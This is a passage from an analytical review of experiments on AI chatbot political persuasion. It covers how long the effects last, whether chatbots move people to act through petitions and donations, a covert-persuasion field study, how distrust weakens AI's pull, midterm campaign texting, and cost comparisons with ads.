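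For the tuition question, the text of Chen's paper reports a rise of about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 later, while its appendix lists 15.5 and 6.9. The lower pair is closer to the average of all three questions in the survey. With either pair, a smaller share of the chatbot's effect seems to last on the yes/no question than on the five-point scale. Some people who had switched sides may have switched back while still holding a milder view than they started with.

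Effects on other kinds of attitude have varied much more. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats chatted for five minutes either with a bot that discussed how Republicans think about environmental policy or with one that talked about cats and dogs. The first bot made participants feel warmer towards Republicans, but most of the effect had faded a week later, when 84% of participants returned.

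By contrast, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports no detectable decay after two weeks. Its 400 participants rated how willing they were to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect of the AI dialogue was 0.187 scale points both immediately and two weeks later. But the confidence interval for the change extends about 0.09 points in either direction, so the effect could have shrunk by nearly half without the experiment detecting it. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) also reports durable effects, but only 47 people, mostly in their early twenties, completed its follow-up after about two weeks, which is too few to show much about how quickly an effect fades.

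### Ten months after the expert experiments

The longest follow-up was of the experiments in which AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back the control group and everyone an AI or a human had tried to persuade. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 of 4,055 people (69%) returned, a high rate after so long. The typical delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five for the third.

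Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9), so it was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI's lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4).

AI's lead over humans didn't disappear, but the data are too imprecise to show whether its arguments last longer. AI kept 14% of its effect and humans kept 5%. If we treat the immediate effects as exact, the intervals run from 3% to 26% for AI and from zero to 26% for humans.

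Hackenburg and colleagues looked for signs that AI's effect faded faster and found none, although there was good reason to expect it. People who have thought an argument through tend to keep the resulting opinion longer than people who have merely gone along with it, and the AI sent long messages almost instantly, which may have left little time for counterarguments.

They also argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts for months. This is convincing for the part of the effect that lasted, but we still don't know how much of the other 11 points was a real change of mind that faded and how much was only politeness during the survey.

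The 1.9 points warrant some caution. The interval for AI's effect comes close to zero, and Hackenburg and colleagues had not preregistered the follow-up, although they used the same statistical models as in the original analysis. Return rates were similar after AI and human conversations, and AI's lead over humans remained when the researchers allowed for uneven dropout. But these checks support the comparison between AI and humans more directly than the comparison with the control group.

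The fourth experiment, on charity, had a different kind of follow-up. About four and a half months after talking to Claude or a canvasser, participants received another £1 bonus and chose how much to give to Save the Children. Neither conversation had a detectable effect on this second choice. Claude's lead over the canvassers was 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0), down from 14.7 pence the first time.

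This null result doesn't show that willingness to give fades faster than opinions do. If Claude had kept 14% of its original lead, the same share as for policy views, the lead would have been about 2 pence, well inside the interval. The second donation was also a slightly different choice, since some people had already given to the charity and may have felt they had done their part.

### Human persuasion fades too

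Chen's chatbot and the teacher's video kept almost exactly the same share of their effects after five weeks, so there is no sign in this comparison that AI persuasion fades unusually quickly or slowly. Other attempts to change people's minds have also lost some of their effect over time. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* cites research in which the effects of single conversations between Democrats and Republicans had faded by three months, and brief online treatments had lost much of their effect within two weeks.

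There are exceptions, such as the field experiments Hackenburg and colleagues cite, in which canvassers durably changed political attitudes through long conversations. Those results are one reason the researchers recruited canvassers for their own study. But these canvassers typed to strangers instead of visiting them at home, which may have made the conversations less memorable.

### Why one rate of decay doesn't fit

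The simplest model of forgetting is a constant rate, in which the same fraction of the remaining effect disappears every month. If a fraction *r* survives each month, the share left after *t* months is

share left = *r*^*t*

The British conversations kept roughly 40% of their effect after one month. At that rate, the share left after ten months would be

0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001, or 0.01%

Under the model, an effect of 12.9 points would shrink to about a thousandth of a point. The expert experiments found that 1.9 points, or 14%, remained. Even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect and about 300 times the prediction. The shorter delay in the third experiment does not explain the difference, since under the model only 1% of the effect would be left after five months.

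The calculation also fails in reverse. An effect that shrinks at a constant rate and has 14% left after ten months must keep about 82% of its size each month, but the effect of the British conversations had half that share left after a month.

A better description is that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. Suppose that 14% of the effect is permanent and the rest loses 70% of its size every month:

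share left = 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.3^*t*

This curve gives 40% after one month and 14% after ten. It predicts about 22% after two months, which researchers could check by recontacting participants then. The fit to the one- and ten-month figures is weak evidence for the curve, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points.

The two results also don't show how a single effect changes over time, because the British conversations used GPT-4o, while the expert experiments used several newer models, different people and a different set of issues. The effects of the newer models' arguments may last longer. Measuring how the effect fades would require one experiment that randomly assigned people to return after a week, a month, three months or a year.

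Still, a fast loss followed by a slow one makes sense if people answer surveys from whatever comes to mind, as Zaller argued. Within weeks they would forget most of the chatbot's claims and fall back on their usual reasons. A few people may have learned something they still find relevant months later. An average of 1.9 points could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that one person in ten is still 19 points from where they would have been.

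### Why conspiracy beliefs may be different

The reduction in conspiracy beliefs lasted even though most persuasion fades this quickly, perhaps because the evidence addressed each person's reasons for believing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that earlier attempts to correct such beliefs failed because the evidence wasn't convincing enough or didn't address what the particular person believed. Someone might think explosives brought down the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. If they learn that steel loses much of its strength long before it melts, they lose that reason for their belief, and it may not come back. An opinion about taxes rests on values and many competing considerations, so removing one of them changes the opinion less.

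People also hear political arguments all the time. If a chatbot persuades a voter to support higher taxes, the voter will soon hear the opposing arguments again from friends, newspapers and politicians. Few people regularly hear arguments that the moon landing was staged, although committed believers may seek them out online.

These explanations are plausible, but factual corrections don't always last. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026), Hyunjin Song, Je Hoon Chae and Tim Groeling ran two preregistered experiments on fact-checks with 6,983 people. The fact-checks improved beliefs immediately, but often only temporarily. If the conspiracy result is right, the change in belief can't have lasted only because it was about facts. It may have lasted because of the length of the conversation or the way it answered each person's own evidence.

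In 2026, *Science* published a warning to readers about the conspiracy study. Phelan summarizes it in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for excluding participants, and a coding error had added extra rows to the public dataset. They told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

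The correction seems to leave the main finding intact, but the evidence that the effect lasts is narrower than the total sample suggests. *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, a data record updated in September 2026, covers 2,044 people with complete answers before and after the conversation. Only the first experiment, with 748 people after screening, included later surveys. The original article, as quoted by Nieman Lab at the time, said that the effect "persisted undiminished for at least 2 months". The abstract in the updated record says only that the effect remained, which would also be true if part of it had faded.

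The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that campaigns against antisemitism, supported a study of chatbot conversations about antisemitic conspiracy theories. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* also reports a durable reduction in belief. These findings don't show that false beliefs last equally long when a chatbot promotes them. In the first of their 2026 experiments, Costello and colleagues had to correct the participants within minutes, so they couldn't observe what would have happened to an uncorrected belief.

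### Persuasion just before a vote

Because the effect fades, a single conversation is less likely to change a person's politics permanently. It could still affect an election if the effect lasts until polling day.

Both curves above imply that about 80% of an effect on policy views would remain after a week and about 60% after two. A 12.9-point shift would still be about 10 points a week later. These figures may be too high, since warmth towards the other party had mostly faded within a week, and no one was recontacted about policy until at least four weeks after the conversation. Estimates for the first few days, the period that matters most to a campaign, are therefore largely guesswork.

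Timing also mattered in Lin's American experiment, which took place about two months before the 2024 election. An average shift of 2 to 3 points would have shrunk to 1 point or less by early October and probably further by November. The same conversations just before the vote would have had less time to fade, but they might also have had a smaller initial effect. In the field experiments on human campaigns that Kalla and Broockman pooled, early contact sometimes changed people's preferences, but the change faded before election day, and contact close to the election had hardly any effect on vote choice. A late AI campaign would reach the same voters, who by then have heard most of the arguments and are hearing the other side's too.

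Persuasion can have a permanent effect even if the attitude change is brief, because it needs to last only until someone donates, signs a contract or casts a postal vote. For example, when participants gave Save the Children an extra 15 pence after talking to Claude, the charity kept the money even after their enthusiasm wore off.

### Repeated conversations

A persuader can also make up for decay by coming back. Suppose that each conversation moves someone by 10 points and that 40% of the effect is left a month later. With one conversation a month, the total effect would be 10 points after the first, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and it would level off at

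10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points

Just before each new conversation, the effect would have fallen to about 6.7 points. Repeating the conversation monthly would therefore maintain a moderate effect but wouldn't keep increasing it.

This calculation assumes that every conversation works as well as the first, so it probably overestimates the effect. For weekly conversations, with 80% left after each week, it levels off at an implausible 50 points. People who already agree have less room to move, and a chatbot eventually runs out of new arguments. Chen and colleagues do expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and feel attached to them. But in the quiz experiment that compared Claude with paid amateurs, Claude's advantage shrank from question to question as people caught it arguing for wrong answers.

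*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (2025) tested the effect of repeated chatbot use. Over four weeks, participants repeatedly judged whether news items were true, with and without a chatbot's help. The chatbot made them more accurate while it was helping, and its influence may have grown over the weeks. When they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy declined. They had apparently learned to follow the chatbot but not to judge news themselves, which would make them easy to mislead if it started giving bad advice.

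That experiment was about judgments of news, and its evidence for growing influence is tentative. Hackenburg and colleagues list the effect of repeated conversations among the main open questions from their work, since people who use a chatbot every day give it many chances to persuade them.

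## From survey experiments to actions and everyday use

In most of the experiments so far, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot and then measured their opinions on a rating scale. The effects might shrink when people have to act on their opinions, or when they can talk to a chatbot about whatever they like. In 2026, researchers began to test both possibilities.

### Getting people to sign petitions

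*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, who gave 17,950 responses. Each participant was randomly assigned one of eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, democratic reform and animal welfare. The treatment group then talked for about seven minutes with a model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that tried to get them to sign. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

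Participants who said they were willing to sign had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and click a button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step.

In the first experiment, the share of people who signed a petition was 12.8 percentage points higher among those who talked to the persuasive AI than in the control group. In the second, which used instructions designed to get people to act, the difference was 19.7 points. People who talked to the persuasive AI in the first experiment also gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from a bonus. They made a few more clicks in a tedious task that raised money for it, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

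These are large effects for such a short conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomized experiments on petitions and found that their own effects were comparable to, and often larger than, those of methods such as face-to-face canvassing. The comparison is rough because the other experiments varied widely and because Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, whereas canvassers don't pay the people they talk to.

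AI can also change financial choices. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Herweg, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot promoting the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by over 20 percentage points. A chatbot promoting the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers paid to promote a fund also influenced people, but significantly less than the chatbot did.

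### Changing minds and getting people to act

More surprisingly, the petition experiments found no statistically significant correlation between how much a conversation with the AI raised support for the petition and how much it raised signing. If people signed because the AI had changed their minds, the conversations that raised support most should also have raised signing most. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instructions, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

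Information seems to have affected attitudes much more than actions. In both experiments, the versions of the conversation that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative and not significant. The researchers also tested the information prompt from the British conversation experiments, which tells a model to give many facts. The table shows effects compared with the control group.

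| Outcome | Information prompt | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the petition, first experiment | 0.20 SD | 0.07 SD |
| Signing, first experiment | 12 people in 100 | 13 people in 100 |
| Signing, second experiment | 16 people in 100 | 20 people in 100 |

In the second experiment, the information prompt was the least effective of the eight strategies at getting signatures. The most effective strategy let the model choose among all the other techniques (23.7 people in a hundred). Next came helping people plan when and how they would act (21.2), then building up from small commitments to larger ones (20.6). The information prompt still produced 16.2 extra signatures per hundred people, so facts didn't put people off signing.

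The lack of a correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds. With only 15 versions to compare, a correlation of 0.05 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.47 to 0.55, and with eight strategies the interval is wider still. Noise in each version's estimated effect also pushes any correlation towards zero. These experiments could therefore have missed a moderate relationship between attitudes and actions. The results for the information prompt are better evidence that attitudes and actions differ, because the researchers assigned the prompts at random and the information prompt gave no advantage in signing in either experiment.

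An unplanned analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests a plausible explanation. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among those who had. Someone who already wants nuclear disarmament has little to learn from more facts about warheads, but may never have signed a petition. A sceptic might move a little on the rating scale after reading the facts and still not sign. Political scientists use the term mobilization for getting people who already agree to act, to distinguish it from persuasion.

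This is a serious problem for evaluations that measure only attitudes. In the first petition experiment, the information prompt would have looked almost three times as effective as the other prompts in such an evaluation, although it led to about the same number of signatures. These evaluations could also exaggerate the value of some safeguards. Limiting how many claims a chatbot makes would probably reduce its effect on opinions, but might do little to stop it from getting sympathetic people to sign or donate.

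The same doubt applies to most of the earlier findings about personalization, model size and human persuaders, because they come from attitude ratings. The exceptions are tests that measured donations, such as the one in which Hackenburg and colleagues found that Claude raised far more for charity than professional canvassers did.

Petitions are a fairly easy test of persuasion because signing one takes a minute. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to decisions such as getting vaccinated. They also paid participants to talk to the AI. The strategies differed so little in their effect on signing that the researchers suspect the main difficulty in persuading people to act is getting them to engage at all.

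### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

One way around that difficulty is to persuade people through a chatbot they already use. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in a preregistered field experiment with 3,160 participants, who were randomly assigned to three groups:

- **Hidden persuasion:** a custom-built chatbot that argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without making the attempt obvious.
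- **Ordinary chatbot:** an unmodified chatbot.
- **Open persuasion:** an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

A single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, more than ten times as far as eight weeks of hidden persuasion, which moved them by 0.034. On a yes/no question about the policy, the conversation's effect is equivalent to 21 people in a hundred changing sides, compared with 1 in a hundred for the hidden persuasion.

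The open conversation worked about as well as the chatbots that argued about immigration in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which Kalla co-wrote. This makes the small effect of hidden persuasion harder to attribute to unusually stubborn participants or to questions that were bad at detecting change. The same kind of persuasion that works in a survey also worked here, as long as people were put into a conversation about the policy.

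The average effect of hidden persuasion depends on how often the topic came up and how persuasive the chatbot was when it did. If hidden arguments work as well as an open conversation, the topic needed to come up for only about one user in eleven to produce the result (0.36 / 11 is about 0.033). If it came up for everyone, hidden arguments were only about a tenth as effective as an open conversation. Hidden persuasion would become more effective in the first case if people began to discuss politics with chatbots more often, but it would remain weak in the second.

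Timing may also explain part of the gap. The open conversation came at the end, while some of the hidden arguments may have been weeks old when participants gave their final answers. But fading alone can't explain the whole gap. In the British experiments, effects shrank by 60% within a month. If an effect of 0.36 SD shrank that much, it would still be 0.14 SD, or four times the effect of the hidden persuasion.

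The sample is large enough that hidden persuasion is unlikely to have had a big effect. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people. If first and final ratings have a correlation of 0.75, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 0.06 SD. By this rough calculation, the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion could be zero or nearly 0.1 SD, but it is very unlikely to be close to the effect of one open conversation.

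Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. That seems right for a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up. The experiment is weaker evidence about a chatbot that keeps steering the conversation towards politics, although users would be more likely to notice the steering and could switch to another chatbot. It also tested persuasion on one economic policy per participant, not a general attempt to shift someone's politics.

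*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in an earlier experiment, which compared models that only answered political questions with models instructed to argue for a side. Only the models told to argue had a detectable persuasive effect. The estimate for ordinary informational conversations was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A chatbot's mild political slant therefore seems much less persuasive than a deliberate argument.

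### What happens when people distrust the chatbot

Participants in most experiments have no particular reason to distrust the chatbot, but in real politics, opponents would give voters one. Donald Trump has called AI "woke", and some Democrats have accused it of reproducing racial and gender bias.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how accusations of political bias affect an LLM's ability to persuade. Their preregistered experiment included 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits shrink a nation's wealth. GPT-4.1 tried to talk each person out of the belief in a three-round conversation.

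Before the conversation, one group saw a blank screen. Another read that AI models can have biases, which companies try to correct, with no suggestion of which side the models favor. Two more groups read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. One of these two also read about the possible political loyalties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with Donald Trump (for Democrats) or Nancy Pelosi (for Republicans).

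| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement, on a 0–4 scale | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Blank screen | 1.20 | – |
| Warning about skewed data | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| Same warning, plus Altman | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

The stronger warning also cut the share of people who completely reversed their view, from 34.4% to 22.1%. It worked on supporters of both parties, with no significant difference between them.

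The real loss was probably a little greater than 28%. Everyone in the experiment talked to the chatbot, so the figures include changes in people's answers that would have happened without it. The researchers had selected people who held a mistaken belief, and some of them would have given a milder answer the second time anyway. If such changes made up 0.2 points of each fall, the chatbot's own effect would have dropped from 1.0 to 0.66 points, a loss of 34%.

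In the transcripts, people who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more than the control group. This fits the results of *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued less and were persuaded more. Many saw little point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind. Calling the chatbot a partisan opponent may give people a reason to argue.

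It's less clear whether telling people that a chatbot is trying to persuade them has the same effect. Disclosing this intent reduced persuasion in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a UK experiment with 1,500 people. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also reports that preparing people beforehand offered some protection.

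But in *Just the Facts* (2026), telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference to how much the conversations reduced their belief in conspiracy theories. The warning reduced the effect by an estimated 1.8 points, from about 11 points, and the interval ran from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 2.5. The 28% loss that DiGiuseppe and Robison found would be about 3 points here, so this experiment can't rule out an effect that large. In Herweg's investment experiment, the chatbot remained just as influential when participants knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

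People may care more about which side a chatbot is on than about whether it is trying to persuade them. But the chatbot kept most of its persuasive effect even when participants saw a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician they disliked. Distrust makes AI less persuasive, but people who keep reading its replies may still change their minds.

### AI texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns can start political conversations themselves by texting voters, and in 2026 a growing number of US campaigns let AI handle the replies. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used chatbots to text voters.

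Before an election for the Wisconsin Supreme Court in April, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, had an AI assistant text more than 1.1 million undecided voters. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), just over 10,000 replied, or only about 0.9%. Taylor won by far too large a margin to tell whether the texts helped. Tadepalli cites a campaign in the midterms that got replies from 1.7% of the voters it targeted. Between 10% and 20% of the people who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three in every thousand voters targeted.

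Companies that sell the technology sometimes give higher figures. In NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, Marty Santalucia of Vector Political said 5% to 10% of people respond. But he also said 2.5 million texts had led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. Both statements could be true if the company texted people several times or if many replies didn't become conversations.

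The people who reply are also unlikely to be typical voters. Those who follow politics closely are probably more willing to discuss it with a campaign's chatbot, and by Zaller's account they are harder to persuade. Others may reply because they already support the candidate. The petition experiments suggest that a chatbot could still help by getting supporters to act. Ordinary political texts can also raise turnout, but only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*.

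### Would we see AI persuasion if it worked?

Tadepalli argues that the experiments' findings haven't held up in the real world, because if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, we should be able to see it working. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the midterms and admitted that the ads weren't very effective. Republicans spent about 90% of that money and lost badly. Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations that used ChatGPT and attracted almost no real audience.

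The argument relies most on the polls. Tadepalli reasons that if AI had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans would have done better than the polls predicted. But the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

This evidence can rule out an enormous effect, but it can't say much about a realistic one. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 1.7% reply. If each conversation works as well as those in Lin's American experiment, about 1.5 in every hundred people who reply will change their vote. That gives

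100,000 × 0.017 × 0.015 ≈ 26 votes

or about 0.03 percentage points. A polling error of four points would hide an effect more than a hundred times as large. By Lehr's rule of thumb, even a randomized experiment would need about 60 million voters in each group to detect it reliably. The result would be similar if the conversations were several times as effective, because so few people reply.

The polls also have other problems as a test. In many elections they miss by several points for reasons unrelated to AI, such as one party's supporters being less willing to answer. If an ad changes someone's mind in September, polls in October will already include the change. And Republicans might have lost by slightly more without their AI ads.

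More importantly, AI-generated ads don't test the claim that AI is superhuman at persuasion, which is based on live conversations. In single messages, AI has mostly been about as persuasive as human writers, so an ad made with AI should work about as well as any other ad. Few campaigns tried using AI to converse with voters. In a 2026 survey published by the newsletter Anchor Change, 87% of campaign professionals said they used AI at least several times a week, but mostly for research, news monitoring and drafting. Only 18% used it for chatbots or automated replies to voters.

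Tadepalli also asks whether readers have ever seen a bot account change anyone's mind. Not having seen it is weak evidence that bots don't persuade people, since good bots would be harder to notice than clumsy ones.

Tadepalli's explanation is better than the election evidence. Participants in experiments volunteer their attention for long conversations full of information, and they trust the AI by default. Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion". A canvasser has to keep residents from closing the door, and a chatbot that texts strangers also has to hold their attention. The response rates support the point about attention directly, with no need to interpret an election result. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment supports the point about trust, although it suggests that losing trust matters much less than losing the audience.

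AI has improved quickly at tasks with answers that a computer can check, but people disagree about whether it will improve as much at vaguer tasks, such as choosing good research questions. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a rare chance to compare test results on a vague task with what happens in the world. But the midterms mainly show that voters ignored the texts, not that AI argued badly once voters replied, so they provide little evidence about whether AI will be good at research.

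### Attention as the bottleneck

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, makes a more cautious version of Tadepalli's argument that persuasion in studies does not translate into real-world persuasion. Simon accepts that AI can change people's minds but doubts that this will matter as much as some people claim. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and shifting an opinion they already hold is harder still.

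The evidence is stronger for attention as the obstacle. In the experiments, AI often changed people's existing opinions once they were in a conversation, including the views that Kalla's open conversation argued against. David Rand, whose team ran the experiments during national elections, also thinks attention is a major obstacle. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) reports his point that chatbots can persuade only people who engage with them.

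Simon expects these limits to hold back good uses of AI as well as bad ones. A health service that wants a chatbot to talk people out of smoking has to find smokers willing to talk to it. Chatbots meant to correct conspiracy theories face the same problem, since the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to ask for one.

How long these limits last depends on whether people choose to discuss politics with chatbots. A voter who ignores a campaign's text might still ask their usual chatbot which candidate would lower their rent, and read the whole answer. Kalla's experiment suggests that such conversations currently have very little combined effect over eight weeks, but they would matter more if people came to rely on chatbots for political advice.

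## Effect per person, reach and cost as measures of risk

A campaign won't gain much by making its chatbot more persuasive if hardly anyone replies to it. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (Tappin, 2025) makes a similar argument about digital persuasion in general, including ads, misinformation and AI propaganda. Most studies measure how far a message moves the people who are shown it, but Tappin thinks audience size usually matters more because it varies more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while very persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

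The choice of measure affects which uses of AI look dangerous. The chatbots that beat champion debaters are the main worry if the measure is effect per person, and a message that persuades one reader in a thousand looks harmless. But that message could have more total influence than the chatbots if it costs almost nothing and millions of people read it.

### Combining reach and effect

Both views fit into one formula:

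people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect × share retained

The effect here is the net share of engaged people who change sides. The share retained is the fraction of that effect that remains when it matters, for example on polling day.

Suppose a campaign texts a million voters, 1% of them talk to its chatbot, and the chatbot persuades 10% of those who do. If the effect doesn't fade, the campaign has persuaded 1,000 people. An ad that persuades 0.1% of its viewers would also persuade 1,000 people if all million voters watched it, even though the chatbot's effect would look a hundred times as large in a survey experiment.

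A campaign with a fixed budget also needs to know the cost per persuaded voter, which is the money spent to reach people divided by the net number who change their position.

### The $48 chatbot and the $100 ad

Chen and colleagues estimated this cost for chatbots and for ads. They started from their first survey experiment, in which the chatbot and the teacher's video each left about 5 more people in a hundred supporting in-state tuition after five weeks. They then worked out what it would cost to reach people outside a survey.

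For ads, the researchers used the price of YouTube ads that viewers can't skip, which campaign practitioners told them was about $50 per 1,000 views in the 2024 election, or 5 cents a view. They assumed that an ad has only 1% as much effect in the real world as in a survey. An ad that persuades 5 in 100 people in a survey would then persuade 1 in 2,000 viewers, at a cost of $100 per person persuaded.

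The researchers considered three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. They first ran ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. The ads reached 14,523 accounts and led to 650 clicks, but only 55 people wrote anything to the chatbot. The researchers then offered $1 for a conversation, and 102 people wrote something. They also calculated the cost of recruiting people through Prolific. They assumed that every conversation would be as persuasive as those in the survey, which meant that 20 conversations would persuade one person.

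| Method | Cost per view or conversation | Number needed to persuade one person | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 2,000 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 20 | $48 |
| Chatbot, through Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 20 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Meta without a reward | $3.68 | 20 | $74 |

The journal version of the paper gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) compares this with the $100 for traditional methods, and Simon cites the same comparison when calling AI persuasion "dirt cheap", at least in theory.

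### The assumption that decides the ranking

Chatbots look cheaper only because Chen and colleagues assumed that ads lose 99% of their survey effect in the real world and that chatbots lose none. The researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated how well chatbots would work. The next table shows the results if both methods keep the same share of their effect.

| Share of survey effect kept | Ad | Chatbot |
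|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341 to $526 |
| 60% | $1.67 | $80 to $123 |
| 100% | $1 | $48 to $74 |

The published comparison uses the ad's cost from the top row and the chatbot's from the bottom row. A chatbot conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as an ad view and has the same effect in the survey, so the chatbot's cost exceeds the ad's by that same factor within any single row.

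The 1%, 14% and 60% are the lowest, median and highest estimates from Chen and colleagues' survey of experts. Even if chatbots keep their full effect, ads are far cheaper at the median estimate, and they are still cheaper if they keep only a little over 2% of their own effect.

The researchers used the lowest estimate because field experiments have often found that campaigns persuade almost nobody, and because experts tend to be overconfident about which messages work. But the same scepticism should apply to claims about how well chatbots persuade.

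The researchers also chose a high price for ads, the $50 per 1,000 views that practitioners reported. Google's own figures for these YouTube ads are $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 views. At Google's prices, an ad would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter even if it kept only 1% of its effect. The $50 price may be realistic close to an election, when campaigns bid against each other, but a campaign that started earlier could pay less.

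A 14% share is probably too low for chatbots. The experts were estimating the effect of a video that people may ignore while waiting for something else, whereas someone who types a reply to a chatbot is paying some attention. But 100% is too high. In the Meta trial with a reward, 59% of people who opened the chat wrote nothing. The $53 estimate includes anyone who wrote at least one message, while a typical participant in the survey experiment took four turns. Counting only the 73 people who wrote at least twice raises the cost to $73. The researchers also compared transcripts and found that people from Prolific were more willing to engage than people from Meta. If chatbots keep half of their survey effect, they cost $96 to $147 per persuaded voter and lose most of their advantage, even with ads at 1%.

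Newer models don't change this cost comparison much. In the August 2025 experiment on in-state tuition, chatbots persuaded about one and a half times as many people as the ad did. If both keep the same share of their effect over time, a chatbot is still 32 to 49 times as expensive as an ad per person persuaded. To match an ad that costs $7 per person persuaded, a chatbot that costs $2.39 per conversation would have to persuade a third of the people it talks to for at least five weeks.

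A "persuaded voter" here is also only someone who now supports cheaper tuition for immigrants, and votes are harder to change than views on a policy. The chatbots in the 2024 US election experiment changed about 1.5 votes in a hundred. At these prices, that comes to $159 to $245 per vote before any of the effect fades. An ad that changes one vote in a hundred in a survey, and keeps 14% of that effect, would cost about $36 per vote.

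These figures are too rough to plan a campaign around, but they give no good reason to think that recruiting strangers to talk to a chatbot persuades them more cheaply than showing them an ad.

### How far paid recruitment can go

A method that costs little per person can still be limited by how many people it can reach. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500.

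Meta has a much larger audience. In the trial with a reward, 8,253 people saw the ad and 73 of them wrote at least two messages, or 0.88%. Chen and colleagues calculated what would happen if 130 million people, about half of American adults, saw the same ad:

130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000

The 0.05 combines the effect of the conversation with the share that remained after five weeks. At the trial's prices, this campaign would cost about $4 million. The researchers think 57,000 may be an upper limit, because people respond more readily to a university than to other senders.

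They conclude that ads are much easier to scale up, but their estimates don't show this very clearly. They calculate that a month of YouTube ads would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, fewer than the national Meta campaign. The ads would persuade more people than that campaign only if they kept more than 1% of their effect. If they kept 14%, they would persuade 294,000 people.

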